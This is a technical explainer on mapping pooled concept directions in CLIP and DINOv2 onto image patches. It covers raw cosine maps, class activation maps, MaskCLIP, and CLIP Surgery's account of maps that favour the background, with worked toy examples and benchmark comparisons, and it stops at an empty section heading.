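# Mapping pooled concept directions onto image patches in CLIP and DINOv2

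## From a pooled concept to a map of patches

CLIP and DINOv2 are neural networks that turn images into vectors (lists of numbers). OpenAI published CLIP in 2021, and Meta published DINOv2 in 2023. Researchers use both as general-purpose encoders by freezing the network and building classifiers, search tools or segmentation systems on its output. For each image, the encoder produces a pooled embedding, which is a single vector for the whole image, and a grid of vectors, one for each small square, or patch, of the image.

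A concept such as "dog" is usually a direction in the space of pooled embeddings. The further an image's pooled embedding extends along that direction, the more strongly the model associates the image with dogs. Each patch also has a vector, so we can compare it with the same direction and colour the patch by its score. In plain CLIP, the resulting heatmap is noisy, and the lawn often scores higher than the dog. Researchers have proposed several explanations and even more fixes, and judging between them requires some knowledge of how the encoders build their vectors.

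### Patches, attention and pooling

Most of these encoders are vision transformers, which cut the image into equal squares and turn each square into a vector called a patch token. At an input width of 224 pixels, the CLIP model ViT-B/16 (B for "base" size, 16 for the width of a square in pixels) has a grid of 14 by 14 patch tokens. DINOv2's base model has 256 patch tokens, each with 768 numbers (Calvo-González and Fleuret, 2026, *Laminating Representation Autoencoders for Efficient Diffusion*). The network also adds a class token (CLS in most papers), a vector that has no square of its own and gathers information from all the patches. Some versions of DINOv2 also have four register tokens, extra vectors that hold global information which would otherwise occupy patches.

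The tokens then pass through a stack of layers, twelve in the base models. Each layer begins with attention, the step that moves information between tokens. From every token the layer computes three vectors with learned matrices: a query, a key and a value. To update the class token, it takes the dot product of the class token's query with every token's key, converts the results into positive weights that add up to one, and sums the values in those proportions. An output projection maps the sum back into the space of the tokens. If $V$ stands for the value matrix and the output projection multiplied together, the update is

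$$u=\sum_i a_i\,V x_i ,\qquad a_i=\operatorname{softmax}_i\!\left(\frac{q\cdot k_i}{C}\right)$$

where $x_i$ is the token at position $i$, $q$ is the class token's query, $k_i$ is the key at position $i$ and $C$ is a constant. The weights $a_i$ settle how much each token counts. The matrix $V$, the value path, settles what content it passes on. (Real layers run a dozen or so such "heads" side by side, each with its own weights and its own $V$, and add up their outputs. One head is enough for most of the argument.)

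After attention, a small feed-forward network, or MLP, processes each token separately. Both steps have a residual connection, which adds the step's input to its output. A token that leaves a layer is therefore the token that entered it plus two updates, so content from early layers can persist into much later ones.

After the last layer, CLIP normalizes the class token and applies a linear output projection into the space that images share with text, which gives the pooled embedding. It discards the final patch tokens. In the last layer, the class token attends to the patch tokens as they enter the layer, so the pooled embedding does not depend on that layer's updates to them. CLIP also has a convolutional version, which ends in an attention layer whose query is the average over all positions. In *Extract Free Dense Labels from CLIP*, Zhou, Loy and Dai (2021) point out that CLIP's training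 uses only this global query in that layer. They describe the transformer version as nearly the same, except that the class token supplies the query and there is a residual connection.

CLIP learns from pairs of images and captions collected from the web. An image encoder and a text encoder map them into a shared space, and the training objective pulls matching pairs together and pushes mismatched pairs apart. The objective doesn't specify which region of an image a word refers to. It is debatable whether CLIP learns local knowledge anyway, but Zhou, Loy and Dai think it must, because matching a photograph with a caption about a batter, a pitch and an umpire requires the encoder to separate the scene into parts and align them with words. Their argument gives a reason to expect local content somewhere in the network, but not specifically in the final patch tokens and in the same coordinates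 as the text.

DINOv2 trains without text, so it has no built-in link to words. It uses self-distillation, in which a "student" network learns to reproduce the output of a "teacher" whose weights are a slowly moving average of the student's past weights. The two networks receive different crops of the same image, randomly flipped and recoloured, and training pushes their class tokens to agree. A second objective hides some patches from the student and trains it to match the teacher's output at those positions. DINOv2's final patch tokens are therefore trained directly, unlike CLIP's.

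### Where a concept direction comes from

For CLIP, the concept direction usually comes from the text encoder. It is the embedding of a phrase such as "a photo of a dog", often averaged over many phrasings. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training*, average over 85 sentence templates for each category.

A linear probe needs labelled images instead. One fits a linear classifier to the pooled embeddings of pictures with and without dogs, and uses its weight vector as the concept direction. This works with any encoder, including DINOv2. But a classifier uses whatever helps it predict the label. If most of the dogs in the training set stand on grass, the direction will partly encode grass, and a heatmap that highlights the lawn is then partly reflecting the direction accurately rather than failing to localize the dog. Text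 embeddings carry a similar risk, because captions tend to mention things that occur together.

Sparse autoencoders supply directions without a list of concepts drawn up beforehand. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers then inspect the directions and name the ones that seem to stand for something. The network can learn from pooled embeddings or from patch tokens. *ClasSAE* (2026), a variant that ties dictionary features to classes, includes a demonstration on the patch tokens of DINOv3, the successor of DINOv2, in which every patch received the label of its whole image. On a photograph of a Siamese cat and an American Staffordshire terrier, the features assigned to each animal's class fired on that animal. One photograph is weak evidence, but labels as global as a caption still produced local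 features here, so image-level labels cannot be the whole obstacle. The autoencoder learned these features on patches, whereas the difficulty in CLIP concerns directions that are learned in pooled space and then applied to patches.

### The raw map and three ways to score it

Let $w$ be a concept direction in the pooled space and $z_i$ the final patch token at position $i$ after the same normalization and output projection that CLIP applies to the class token. The raw map is the cosine similarity of the two at every position:

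$$s_i=\frac{w\cdot z_i}{\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert z_i\rVert}$$

Li and colleagues start from this map, enlarge the grid to the size of the image, and rescale the scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. Rescaling makes maps comparable across images, but it also gives every map a bright spot, even when the concept is absent. *TeD-Loc* (2025), a method for localizing objects without box annotations, tries the dot product without these steps. It also gets poor results from unmodified CLIP, and concludes from them that a class's text embedding need not correlate with the embeddings of patches that show the class.

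Papers on this problem mostly report one of three measures, two of which are mean intersection over union (mIoU) and pointing accuracy. mIoU is the area shared by the predicted and true regions divided by the total area they cover, averaged over classes. Turning a heatmap into a predicted region requires either a cut-off or, in open-vocabulary segmentation (labelling every pixel with one of a set of classes given as free text), assigning each pixel to the class that scores highest there. Pointing accuracy is the share of cases in which the highest-scoring patch lies inside the true object region. *TraceCLIP* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses bounding boxes as that region, which is slightly generous because the corners of a box usually contain background.

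The third number, score contrast (mSC), is the mean map score on the object minus the mean score off it, averaged first over the images of a class and then over classes, so that a rare class counts as much as a common one. It runs from −100% to 100%, and a negative value means the map is inverted, with higher scores on the background than on the named object. Li and colleagues introduced mSC because a low mIoU can come from either random speckle or an inverted map. By this measure, the raw maps of all five CLIP encoders they tested were inverted. Liu and colleagues report a similar measure, the In–Out Gap, which uses boxes and averages over objects. Its sign has the same meaning as that of mSC, but its scale is different.

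These measures can give conflicting results for the same image. For example, an image might have ten patches, three of them on a dog, with map scores of 1, 0.2 and 0 on the dog's patches and 0.5 on each of the seven background patches. The highest score is on the dog, so the image counts as a success for pointing accuracy. The mean score is 0.4 on the dog and 0.5 off it, so the score contrast is −0.1 and the map is inverted. With a cut-off of 0.4, the predicted region covers eight patches, only one of them on the dog, and the intersection over union is 1/10. With a cut-off of 0.6, only that correct patch remains, and the intersection over union is 1/3.

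The baselines also differ. A map of pure noise hits the object, on average, at a rate equal to the object's share of the image, and a system that labels every pixel "dog" gets an overlap equal to that same share. A pointing accuracy of 20% may therefore be no better than chance for objects that fill a fifth of the image. Score contrast has a natural baseline of zero.

### Pointing along a direction and producing the score

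A heatmap of a concept can show either which patch vectors point along the direction $w$ or which patches produced the pooled score, the number the model uses to associate the image with the concept. People tend to compute the first and interpret it as the second, which is harmless under one kind of pooling.

Suppose the pooled embedding is the plain average of $N$ patch vectors. Then

$$w\cdot\Big(\frac1N\sum_i x_i\Big)=\frac1N\sum_i w\cdot x_i$$

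and the pooled score is exactly the average of the patch scores. The map $w\cdot x_i$ splits the pooled score over the image with nothing left over, and both questions have the same answer.

Class activation maps rest on this identity. Bolei Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, worked with convolutional networks, which pass a grid of feature values up through their layers. Just before the classifier they averaged each feature over all positions, and the classifier then computed a class score as a weighted sum of those averages. To make a map, they applied the class's weights to the feature values at each position separately:

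$$M_c(x,y)=\sum_k w_k^c\, f_k(x,y)$$

where $f_k(x,y)$ is the value of feature $k$ at position $(x,y)$ and $w_k^c$ is its weight for class $c$. The network had learned from image labels only. Yet boxes drawn from its maps gave a top-5 localization error of 37.1% on the 2014 ImageNet challenge, which means that in almost 63% of images at least one of five guesses had both the label and the box right. This success is a large part of why people expected the same recipe to work on CLIP.

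The identity splits the score over the final patch vectors. By the last layer, the vector at one position has taken in content from others, so a high value at position $i$ does not prove that the pixels there mattered. The identity is also sensitive to normalization. Dividing the pooled vector by its length is harmless because it rescales every patch's contribution by the same factor. Dividing each patch vector by its own length, as a cosine map does, breaks the sum, and an unusually long patch vector that supplied much of the pooled score may get only a modest value in the map. Some pooling rules also leave out most patches. If Bolei Zhou and colleagues had kept only the maximum of each feature, only one position would have contributed to the score for that feature.

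CLIP's vision transformers pool through the class token. Leaving out the final normalization and projection, which only lengthen the formula, the score is

$$w\cdot p \;=\; w\cdot c \;+\; \sum_i a_i\, w\cdot (V x_i) \;+\; w\cdot m$$

Here $c$ is the class token as it enters the last layer, which the residual connection carries through, and $m$ is the output of the feed-forward network. The middle term is what the patches add in this layer (the class token also attends to itself, but that part belongs with $c$). Each summand $a_i V x_i$ is a patch contribution, which is the patch's transformed value times the attention weight it receives. The quantity $w\cdot x_i$ does not appear in the expression, so training can raise or lower the pooled score without $w\cdot x_i$ having any particular value or sign.

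For example, suppose there are two patches, each with two coordinates. Let the concept direction be $w=(1,0)$, so that a score is the first coordinate, and let $V$ swap the coordinates. This example ignores $c$ and $m$.

| | Object patch | Background patch |
|---|---|---|
| Patch vector $x_i$ | (−0.2, 1) | (0.5, 0) |
| Raw score $w\cdot x_i$ | −0.2 | 0.5 |
| Transformed value $V x_i$ | (1, −0.2) | (0, 0.5) |
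| Score of the value $w\cdot V x_i$ | 1 | 0 |
| Attention weight $a_i$ | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Contribution to the pooled score | 0.8 | 0 |

The pooled score in this small model is 0.8, all of it from the object, but the raw map gives the object −0.2 and the background 0.5. The map is inverted, so its highest score falls on the background. This happens even though the pooled score is right, the attention weights favour the object, and the direction is the correct one for pooled vectors. Scoring the transformed values instead gives 1 for the object and 0 for the background, which is the idea behind MaskCLIP, the method of Zhou, Loy and Dai.

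The error comes from scoring untransformed patches with $w$. Since $w\cdot(Vx)=(V^{\mathsf T}w)\cdot x$, the direction $V^{\mathsf T}w$ gives an untransformed patch the same score that $w$ gives its transformed value. In the example, that direction is $(0,1)$, and it picks out the object perfectly, so the patch vectors contain the concept in different coordinates from the pooled vector. The raw map exactly accounts for the patches' part of the score if $V^{\mathsf T}w$ is a positive multiple of $w$ and the attention weights are equal. If the weights are unequal, it can still rank the patches' values correctly. In a real layer, each head has its own $V$, so a concept has a dozen such directions, each with its own set of attention weights, and there may be no single direction that can replace $w$.

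Mean pooling would average the same two patch vectors to (0.15, 0.5), giving a pooled score of 0.15, of which the object contributes −0.1 and the background 0.25. The raw map would then accurately show each patch's contribution to the score, but it would still highlight the background. The identity guarantees that the map matches the score, not that the score depends on the right parts of the image.

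Value scores and contributions can also rank patches differently. Suppose the background patch is changed to (0.5, 0.3), so that its transformed value scores 0.3, and the attention weights are 0.1 for the object and 0.9 for the background. The object still has the higher value score, 1 against 0.3, but it contributes only 0.1 to the pooled score, while the background contributes 0.27. Value scores are therefore better for locating the object, and contributions are better for identifying what drove the model's output. Liu and colleagues measure such contributions in actual CLIP encoders.

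A patch's contribution to the pooled score doesn't predict how the score would change if the patch were removed. In the original example, the background patch contributes zero, but deleting it raises the pooled score. The attention weights must sum to one, so the object's weight rises from 0.8 to 1.

This toy example shows that an encoder can have an accurate pooled score and an inverted raw map at the same time, but not that CLIP's maps go wrong for this reason. A trained value matrix does not simply swap coordinates, and we would have to measure how far it turns a given $w$. A real CLIP model's raw map also uses the patch tokens one step later than the example does, after the last layer has mixed them with one another and run them through the feed-forward network. Either operation could make the map worse. Another possible cause is that the residual connection carries older content, which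 was never in text coordinates, into the final patch tokens.

With DINOv2, a user can avoid the problem by averaging the patch tokens and defining concepts on the average. The identity then holds by construction. The effect on accuracy varies with the task. Calvo-González and Fleuret classified images by finding their nearest neighbours among labelled ones. On ImageNet they got 81.9% right with DINOv2's class token and 74.3% with averaged patches, and on a set of pet breeds the gap was wider, 94.5% against 76.1%. On Caltech-101, a collection of everyday object categories, the average did better, 89.5% against 85.9%. The two pooled vectors overlap heavily but are not interchangeable, so a direction fitted to one may not work for the other.

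### How much layout the pooled vector keeps

All this assumes that a concept's location must come from the patches. One way to test whether it can be recovered from the pooled embedding itself is inversion, which means searching for an image whose embedding matches a given one and checking which features of the original reappear. Inversion and heatmaps provide different information, however. Bolei Zhou and colleagues compared their maps with earlier inversion work, which in their view showed what information the features preserve but not how important each part of it was.

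Hoping to reuse DINOv2's existing tokens for image compression, Calvo-González and Fleuret tried to reconstruct a photograph of a dog from its class token. They fed fixed random noise into a small image-generating network and adjusted that network for 20,000 steps, until DINOv2's class token for the generated image was close to the one for the photograph. The generated image recovered the texture and general subject matter but not the dog's pose or position. Using the register tokens gave slightly better results, but objects were still in the wrong place and facing the wrong way.

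The paper describes this as unsurprising, and the training procedure supports that view. DINOv2 is trained to produce the same class token for different crops and mirror images of one photograph. A photograph of a dog on the left and its mirror image should therefore produce nearly equal class tokens, and a token that is the same for both cannot record which side the dog was on.

The published evidence for that inversion is a single example, a dog, judged by eye. Other work gives stronger evidence in the same direction. In *Adapting Self-Supervised Representations as a Latent Space for Efficient Generation*, Gui, Schusterbauer and colleagues (2025) trained a decoder to reconstruct ImageNet pictures from one frozen DINOv2 token. It reached a peak signal-to-noise ratio (a measure of pixel agreement, where higher is closer) of 12.59 decibels from the class token and 12.85 from a register token.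 In *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details*, Drexlin, Hense and Dippel (2026) got 19.49 decibels from DINOv2's full grid of patch tokens, but they used a different kind of decoder, so the gap is only a rough guide. Pixel agreement also mixes colour with layout. Based on their sample images, Gui and colleagues add that the register token holds more information than the class token about where objects are and how they face. When Drexlin and colleagues decoded all four registers without any patches, they recovered some colour and texture but lost most of the objects and spatial detail.

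Another result from Gui and colleagues rules out the simplest explanation, that a single vector is too small to hold a layout. They froze all of DINOv2 except the class token's starting vector, the learned input that produces its first query, and tuned that vector together with the decoder. A penalty kept the resulting class token close to the original. Agreement rose to 14.94 decibels, and when they blended the tokens of two images, the decoded objects moved and rotated smoothly from one arrangement to the other. The patches already held the layout, and the class token could carry a fair amount of it once its queries changed, but DINOv2's ordinary training did not reward it for doing so.

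There is less evidence for CLIP. Gui and colleagues suspect that CLIP's embedding also lacks layout, because matching images to captions never requires exact positions. *Readout Representation (2025)* inverted several encoders with the same kind of noise-fed network, but found the procedure unstable on CLIP. It often produced an image of a single colour, whichever layer supplied the target. The search may have failed in these cases, so they are not good evidence about what CLIP's embedding contains.

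## MaskCLIP: reading patches through the value projection

MaskCLIP is a small change to CLIP's last attention layer that gives each patch its own vector in the text space. Zhou and colleagues first tried loading CLIP's weights into DeepLab, a standard segmentation network, and fine-tuning it on some of a dataset's classes, with an extra module that turned text embeddings into classifier weights. The network did well on those classes but badly on all the others, whichever module they used. They suspected that fine-tuning had broken the link between image features and text, so they looked for a way to get patch-level output from CLIP without changing its weights.

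### The change to the last layer

CLIP's ResNet image encoder pools its grid of features with an attention layer, and a final linear layer maps the result into the space shared with text.

MaskCLIP drops the queries and keys, so it computes no attention weights. It keeps the value projection and the final linear layer, and applies both to each position separately. In code they become 1×1 convolutions, which multiply the vector at every position by the same matrix. The result is a grid of vectors in the same space as the text embeddings. MaskCLIP then assigns each position the class whose text embedding is most similar to its vector.

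In the vision transformer, MaskCLIP keeps the residual connection, so it adds each patch's input back to its projected value. If $V$ again stands for the value and output projections multiplied together, the two versions compute

$$y_i = V x_i \ \ \text{(ResNet)}, \qquad y_i = x_i + V x_i \ \ \text{(vision transformer)}$$

and the transformer's output still has to go through CLIP's final projection. Wang, Mei and Yuille (2023), in *SCLIP*, describe the change as replacing the attention map with an identity matrix, so that each patch attends only to itself.

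The raw map instead comes from running the layer unmodified, with each patch using its own query. Zhou and colleagues attribute its failure to CLIP's training, which used only the global query. On Pascal Context, a set of photographs labelled with 59 kinds of object and surface, the raw map from ViT-B/16 got an mIoU of 9.0 and MaskCLIP got 21.7. On COCO-Stuff, which has 171 classes, the scores were 4.3 and 12.5. With the ResNet-50 encoder, MaskCLIP raised the score from 8.3 to 18.5 on Pascal Context and from 4.6 to 10.2 on COCO-Stuff. A network the same size as ViT-B/16, trained on Pascal Context's own pixel labels, reached 54.5.

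### What the pooling algebra supports

Why should a projected value be comparable with text at all? Zhou and colleagues believe the pooled embedding can describe a whole image because the projected value at each location already captures local content that corresponds to words. For the ResNet, the algebra partly supports them. The final layer $F$ is linear, so it can move inside the sum:

$$p = F\Big(\sum_i a_i v_i\Big) = \sum_i a_i F(v_i)$$

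In this formula, the pooled embedding is a weighted average of the same vectors that MaskCLIP uses. (This holds even if $F$ has a constant term, because the weights add up to one.) The average's dot product with any direction can't exceed the largest dot product among those vectors. So if the pooled vector has a high dot product with "dog", at least one location has a dot product at least as high.

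But that location might not be on the dog. Where the attention weight is close to zero, the value barely affects the pooled embedding, so training hardly constrains the value. A patch of sky whose weight is always near zero could score high for "dog" by accident, and MaskCLIP would show that score at full strength because it discards the weights.

The formula also simplifies the layer by ignoring its separate heads, as Zhou and colleagues say in a footnote. Each head $h$ has its own weights and its own projection, so the true pooled vector and MaskCLIP's vector are

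$$p=\sum_h\sum_i a_i^h V^h x_i, \qquad y_i=\sum_h V^h x_i$$

and $p$ need not be an average of the $y_i$. Suppose one head attends only to the dog and another only to the lawn. Along the "dog" direction, the dog's patch scores 1 in the first head and −2 in the second, and the lawn's patch scores 0 and 0.5. The pooled score is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. MaskCLIP gives the dog 1 − 2 = −1 and the lawn 0.5, so its map is inverted. The −2 never reached the pooled embedding, so training had no reason to correct it. Keeping each head's attention weights would avoid this error, and Liu and colleagues do so when they measure patch contributions.

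Another weakness of the transformer version is that the input it adds back was never in text coordinates. In the earlier two-patch example, the object had a raw score of −0.2 and a value score of 1, and the background had 0.5 and 0. The sums are 0.8 and 0.5, so the object still ranks higher. However, CLIP normalizes a patch before computing its value, so lengthening the patch vector scales the raw score but leaves the value score unchanged. If both patch vectors were four times as long, the object would score −0.8 + 1 = 0.2, below the background's 2 + 0 = 2.

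The algebra is therefore a good reason to look for local content in the value path, particularly in the ResNet. It doesn't guarantee a correct map, so evidence that the map is correct has to come from the segmentation scores.

### Key smoothing and prompt denoising

MaskCLIP's maps are noisy, and Zhou and colleagues propose two refinements that need no training. Key smoothing brings back the discarded keys. Patches with similar keys should get similar labels, so it replaces each patch's class scores with a sum over all patches, weighted by how similar their keys are:

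$$\text{pred}_i \leftarrow \sum_j \cos(k_i,k_j)\,\text{pred}_j$$

Prompt denoising removes any class whose confidence is below 0.5 at every location. Most of the 59 or 171 candidate classes are absent from any one photograph, and each absent class is another label a patch could wrongly receive. This step matters only when classes compete for patches, so it can't improve a heatmap of a single concept.

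On Pascal Context with ViT-B/16, key smoothing raised the mIoU from 21.7 to 23.9, prompt denoising raised it to 23.1, and the two together raised it to 25.5. On COCO-Stuff, the combination raised it from 12.5 to 14.6. Key smoothing can smooth too much, often letting a few classes dominate the image. In one example, every pixel was labeled "horse".

Later work suggests that better smoothing could have helped MaskCLIP much more. In *CLIP-DINOiser*, Wysoczańska, Siméoni and colleagues (2023) averaged MaskCLIP's patch vectors, rather than its class scores, across similar patches. Measuring similarity with CLIP's keys lowered the score on Pascal Context from 25.6 to 23.0, but using DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, raised it to 35.5. They then trained one small convolutional layer on 1,000 unlabelled images to predict DINO's similarities from CLIP's own intermediate features, and the score was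 35.9. Much of MaskCLIP's error is therefore noise that averaging over the right patches removes. CLIP's intermediate features contain the information needed to choose those patches, although its last-layer keys are a poor measure of which patches are similar.

But averaging can't correct a concept direction that includes other concepts. Wysoczańska and colleagues found that their system still confused trains with train tracks, which they attribute to CLIP giving similar features to things that often appear together.

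### MaskCLIP+: training on the noisy maps

Zhou and colleagues also used MaskCLIP to produce training labels. In MaskCLIP+, a DeepLab network is trained to reproduce MaskCLIP's predictions, still using the text embeddings as its classifier. With labels from ViT-B/16 and no human annotation, it reached 31.1 on Pascal Context and 18.0 on COCO-Stuff, up from 21.7 and 12.5 for MaskCLIP itself. The DeepLab network is designed for segmentation and trains on many images, so it can average out errors that vary from one image to the next, but it would not average out an error that MaskCLIP made every time.

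Much larger numbers come from a different task, known as transductive zero-shot segmentation. Here the network gets human labels for some classes, and MaskCLIP labels only the pixels of the remaining, "unseen" classes. After the first tenth of training, by which time the network has usually become better than MaskCLIP, it switches to its own predictions as labels. On the unseen classes, this gave:

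| Dataset | Best earlier method | MaskCLIP+ |
|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC | 35.6 | 86.1 |
| Pascal Context | 20.7 | 66.7 |
| COCO-Stuff | 30.3 | 54.7 |

On Pascal VOC, the mIoU over all classes was 88.1, compared with 88.2 for a network trained with full labels. In an ablation on the same dataset, the network scored 3.7 on the unseen classes without MaskCLIP's labels. Training on those labels raised the score to 72.8, and self-training raised it to 86.1.

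These scores are weak evidence about localization. Only five of Pascal VOC's 20 classes were unseen, and human labels already marked out the other 15, so much of the task was naming the regions that remained. The score of 31.1 on Pascal Context, where MaskCLIP had no such labels, is a fairer measure of how well its maps locate things.

### Gains across datasets and model sizes

The 2026 comparison by Liu and colleagues includes five datasets without a background class. Its figures for plain CLIP and MaskCLIP, all mIoU, come from *ClearCLIP* (Lan, Chen and colleagues, 2024).

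| Dataset | ViT-B/16: CLIP | ViT-B/16: MaskCLIP | ViT-L/14: CLIP | ViT-L/14: MaskCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC (20 classes) | 41.8 | 74.9 | 15.8 | 30.1 |
| Pascal Context (59 classes) | 9.2 | 26.4 | 4.5 | 12.6 |
| COCO-Stuff | 4.4 | 16.4 | 2.4 | 8.9 |
| Cityscapes | 5.5 | 12.6 | 2.9 | 10.1 |
| ADE20K | 2.1 | 9.8 | 1.2 | 6.9 |
| Average | 12.6 | 28.0 | 5.4 | 13.7 |

MaskCLIP more than doubles the average score for both encoders, although Pascal VOC alone accounts for over 40% of the gain for ViT-B/16. Surprisingly, the larger encoder, ViT-L/14, ends up with about half the score of the smaller one. Its proportional gain is slightly larger, but it starts from a much lower score.

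Lan and colleagues attribute this to the residual connection. They found that the content it carries is much larger in the last layer of ViT-L/14 than in that of ViT-B/16, as in the example with patch vectors four times as long. They tested the idea by keeping each patch attending only to itself and removing the residual connection and the feed-forward network. This helped ViT-L/14 a lot and ViT-B/16 only a little. The result fits the algebra: the value path may be nearly as informative in ViT-L/14 as in ViT-B/16, but MaskCLIP adds back a term large enough to obscure it.

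The gap between the two encoders may still be partly an artefact, because Lan and colleagues ran MaskCLIP themselves on ViT-L/14 but copied the ViT-B/16 scores from the paper that introduced TCL, another segmentation method.

### Why published MaskCLIP scores disagree

MaskCLIP's published mIoU with ViT-B/16 on the 59 classes of Pascal Context ranges from 21.7 to 27.4. Zhou and colleagues report 21.7 without refinements. Wysoczańska and colleagues list 23.3 from the TCL paper, 25.6 from their own run and 27.4 from a run with key smoothing. Lan and colleagues give 26.4, which they also credit to the TCL paper.

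The two sets of scores credited to that paper most likely differ because the set with 26.4 on Pascal Context includes key smoothing and the set with 23.3 does not, though neither paper confirms this. The first set is higher on Pascal VOC (74.9 versus 53.7) but lower on Cityscapes (12.6 versus 21.6). In Wysoczańska and colleagues' own runs, key smoothing also raised Pascal VOC, from 61.8 to 71.9, and lowered Cityscapes, from 25.0 to 23.0. It moved scores in the direction of the first set on four of the five datasets, all except ADE20K.

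If so, the average of 28.0 for ViT-B/16 comes from a smoothed MaskCLIP, while the raw map it is compared with is unsmoothed. But most of the gain doesn't depend on smoothing, because Liu and colleagues also evaluated unsmoothed last-layer values themselves, and these averaged 26.3 over the same five datasets, against 11.9 for the final patch tokens.

Other choices move the score by similar amounts:

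- **Weights.** Wysoczańska and colleagues' own runs used OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, whereas Zhou and colleagues used OpenAI's release.
- **Image size.** Zhou and colleagues fed in images of 512 by 512 pixels. Later papers mostly resize the shorter side to 448 pixels and slide a window across the image. When Wang and colleagues varied only the image size, window and stride, the score of their own method on Pascal Context ranged from 32.0 to 35.3.
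- **Post-processing.** Wang and colleagues raised MaskCLIP from 26.4 to 31.5 with a tuned version of PAMR, a procedure that refines the predicted masks. The TCL paper had reported that PAMR made MaskCLIP worse.
- **Selection.** For MaskCLIP, Wang and colleagues report the higher of their own rerun and the published score. Their MaskCLIP row therefore has 24.9 on Cityscapes, about twice the figure in Lan and colleagues' table.

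A difference of three or four points between MaskCLIP scores from different papers therefore means little. The improvement over the raw map is much better supported. On Pascal Context, Zhou and colleagues report a gain of 12.7 points, Wang and colleagues 15.3, and Lan and colleagues 17.2.

### Concept heatmaps from the ResNet

Segmentation uses the value projection to find the best-matching class for each patch. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same projection to show where a single concept appears. Its main aim is to break CLIP's class predictions down into scores for concepts such as "has feathers". It uses a matrix $A$ with one column per concept, and each column starts as the text embedding of a short phrase from lists that GPT-3 generated from class names. With CLIP frozen, training then adjusts $A$ so that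 class predictions made from the concept scores match CLIP's own, with a penalty for moving away from the text embeddings.

To make a heatmap, they take the 7 by 7 grid of vectors that enters the attention pooling of CLIP's ResNet-50. They apply the value and output projections at each position, as MaskCLIP does, scale each vector to length one, and multiply it by $A$ to get a score for every concept. At each position, they divide the scores by the largest absolute value among them and subtract the average over all concepts. They then set negative scores to zero and enlarge the grid to the image's size.

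Subtracting the average probably matters a lot. In the matrix trained for ImageNet-100, a set of 100 object classes, the average cosine similarity between two different concept directions is 0.75, so a patch that scores high on one concept will tend to score high on most of them. The subtraction removes what the concepts share, so the map shows where a concept scores above the average concept. The map therefore depends on which other phrases are in the list.

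Ozdemir and colleagues tested localization on photographs of one bird species, the indigo bunting, with outlines of the bird as ground truth. They chose one concept that fits the species, "a blue-gray body", and one that does not, "a red face".

| Measure | "A blue-gray body" | "A red face" |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing accuracy | 0.967 | 0.017 |
| Share of total activation inside the bird | 0.507 | 0.031 |
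| Overlap (IoU) of the top 10% of the map with the bird | 0.423 | 0.019 |
| Overlap (IoU) of the top 20% of the map with the bird | 0.408 | 0.044 |

The map for the matching concept almost always peaks on the bird, whereas a raw map from plain CLIP rarely does. But about half of the activation lies outside the bird's outline, partly because the grid is coarse and cells at the bird's edge also cover background.

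The 1.7% score for "a red face" is surely below chance, since a random point would land on the bird more often than that in most bird photographs. This is possibly because many of the maps are blank. If "a red face" scores below the average concept everywhere, every cell becomes zero, and the software picks the "highest" cell from a tie, often choosing a corner. The result does show that a phrase being bird-related isn't enough to make the map highlight the bird. It doesn't show that "a red face" would land on the face of a bird that has one, which Ozdemir and colleagues didn't test. The test of "a blue-gray body" is also lenient, since any point on the bird counts as a hit.

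One species and two hand-picked concepts are a small basis for a general claim. The experiment also doesn't include a version without the value projection or one with the original text embeddings in place of $A$, so it can't separate the effect of the value projection from that of the learned matrix or the subtraction.

The learned matrix may differ a lot from the text embeddings it started from. On ImageNet-100, the average cosine similarity between a learned direction and its own text embedding was 0.651, which is lower than the average of 0.692 between the text embeddings of two different concepts. Ozdemir and colleagues take the 0.651 as a sign that the concepts kept their meaning, but better evidence is that the images scoring highest on a learned concept tend to show it. For example, "large wings" retrieves birds, and "large buildings" retrieves city architecture.

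Ozdemir and colleagues also tested whether the concepts affect class predictions. Removing the ten most influential concepts changed the predicted class for 16.9% of images, compared with 1.4% when they removed ten random concepts. That test applies to scores computed from the pooled embedding. The heatmaps omit the attention weights that produced that embedding, so a bright patch may have contributed little to the prediction.

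## CLIP Surgery: why raw CLIP maps favor the background

MaskCLIP improves on the raw map but doesn't explain why the raw map scores the background higher than the object, rather than just being noisy. Li, Wang and colleagues (2022) described this pattern and looked for its cause in *Exploring Visual Explanations for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training*. They made raw maps with two ResNets and three vision transformers on three datasets of outlined objects. Averaged over the datasets, the score contrast was between −19.1% and −23.9% for all five encoders.

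### The pooling explanation

Li and colleagues first tested whether CLIP's image encoder was the cause by replacing it with DINO, whose attention picks out objects much better. The map still highlighted the background, though they show this only with example images.

They then compared ways of pooling the image features. For each method, they froze CLIP's ViT-B/16 and trained two new linear projections, one for images and one for text, on three million captioned images with CLIP's usual objective. They computed the heatmaps from the final patch tokens and the new projections.

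| Pooling during training | mIoU | Score contrast (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, as in CLIP | 17.90 | −13.86 |
| Average | 19.14 | −4.11 |
| Maximum | 35.45 | 16.67 |
| Maximum, with DINO's attention as a mask | 45.52 | 26.16 |

The encoder was frozen, so the patch tokens are identical in all four rows. Changing only the two projections turned an inverted map into a correct one. CLIP's final patch tokens therefore contain the object's location in a form that a linear projection can extract, but the projections that CLIP learned for its class token extract it badly. The same thing happened in the two-patch example, where the right direction for pooled vectors didn't work for patches.

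Li and colleagues give a different explanation, which they call semantic shift. For each channel (coordinate) of the embedding, they took its location to be the patch whose value is closest to the pooled value. Under maximum pooling, these locations cluster in a few places. Under attention or average pooling, they spread out, and many move from the object to the background or the reverse. On Pascal VOC, an average of 193.5 of the 512 channels crossed the object's outline in either direction. For objects that fill between a quarter and three quarters of the image, the average was 248.3. In their view, these crossings match the words to the background and so invert the map.

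The counts are weaker evidence than they look. The patch closest to an average nearly always has a middling value, so averaging alone moves a channel's "location" away from the peak. If an object fills half the image, two unrelated locations would fall on opposite sides of its outline half the time, so a count of 248.3 out of 512 (48%) is close to what chance would produce.

Average pooling can't be a sufficient cause either, because Bolei Zhou and colleagues built class activation maps on average pooling and those maps highlighted the right objects. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem and leave open why CLIP is more sensitive to pooling than models trained on images alone.

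### Reversing the map

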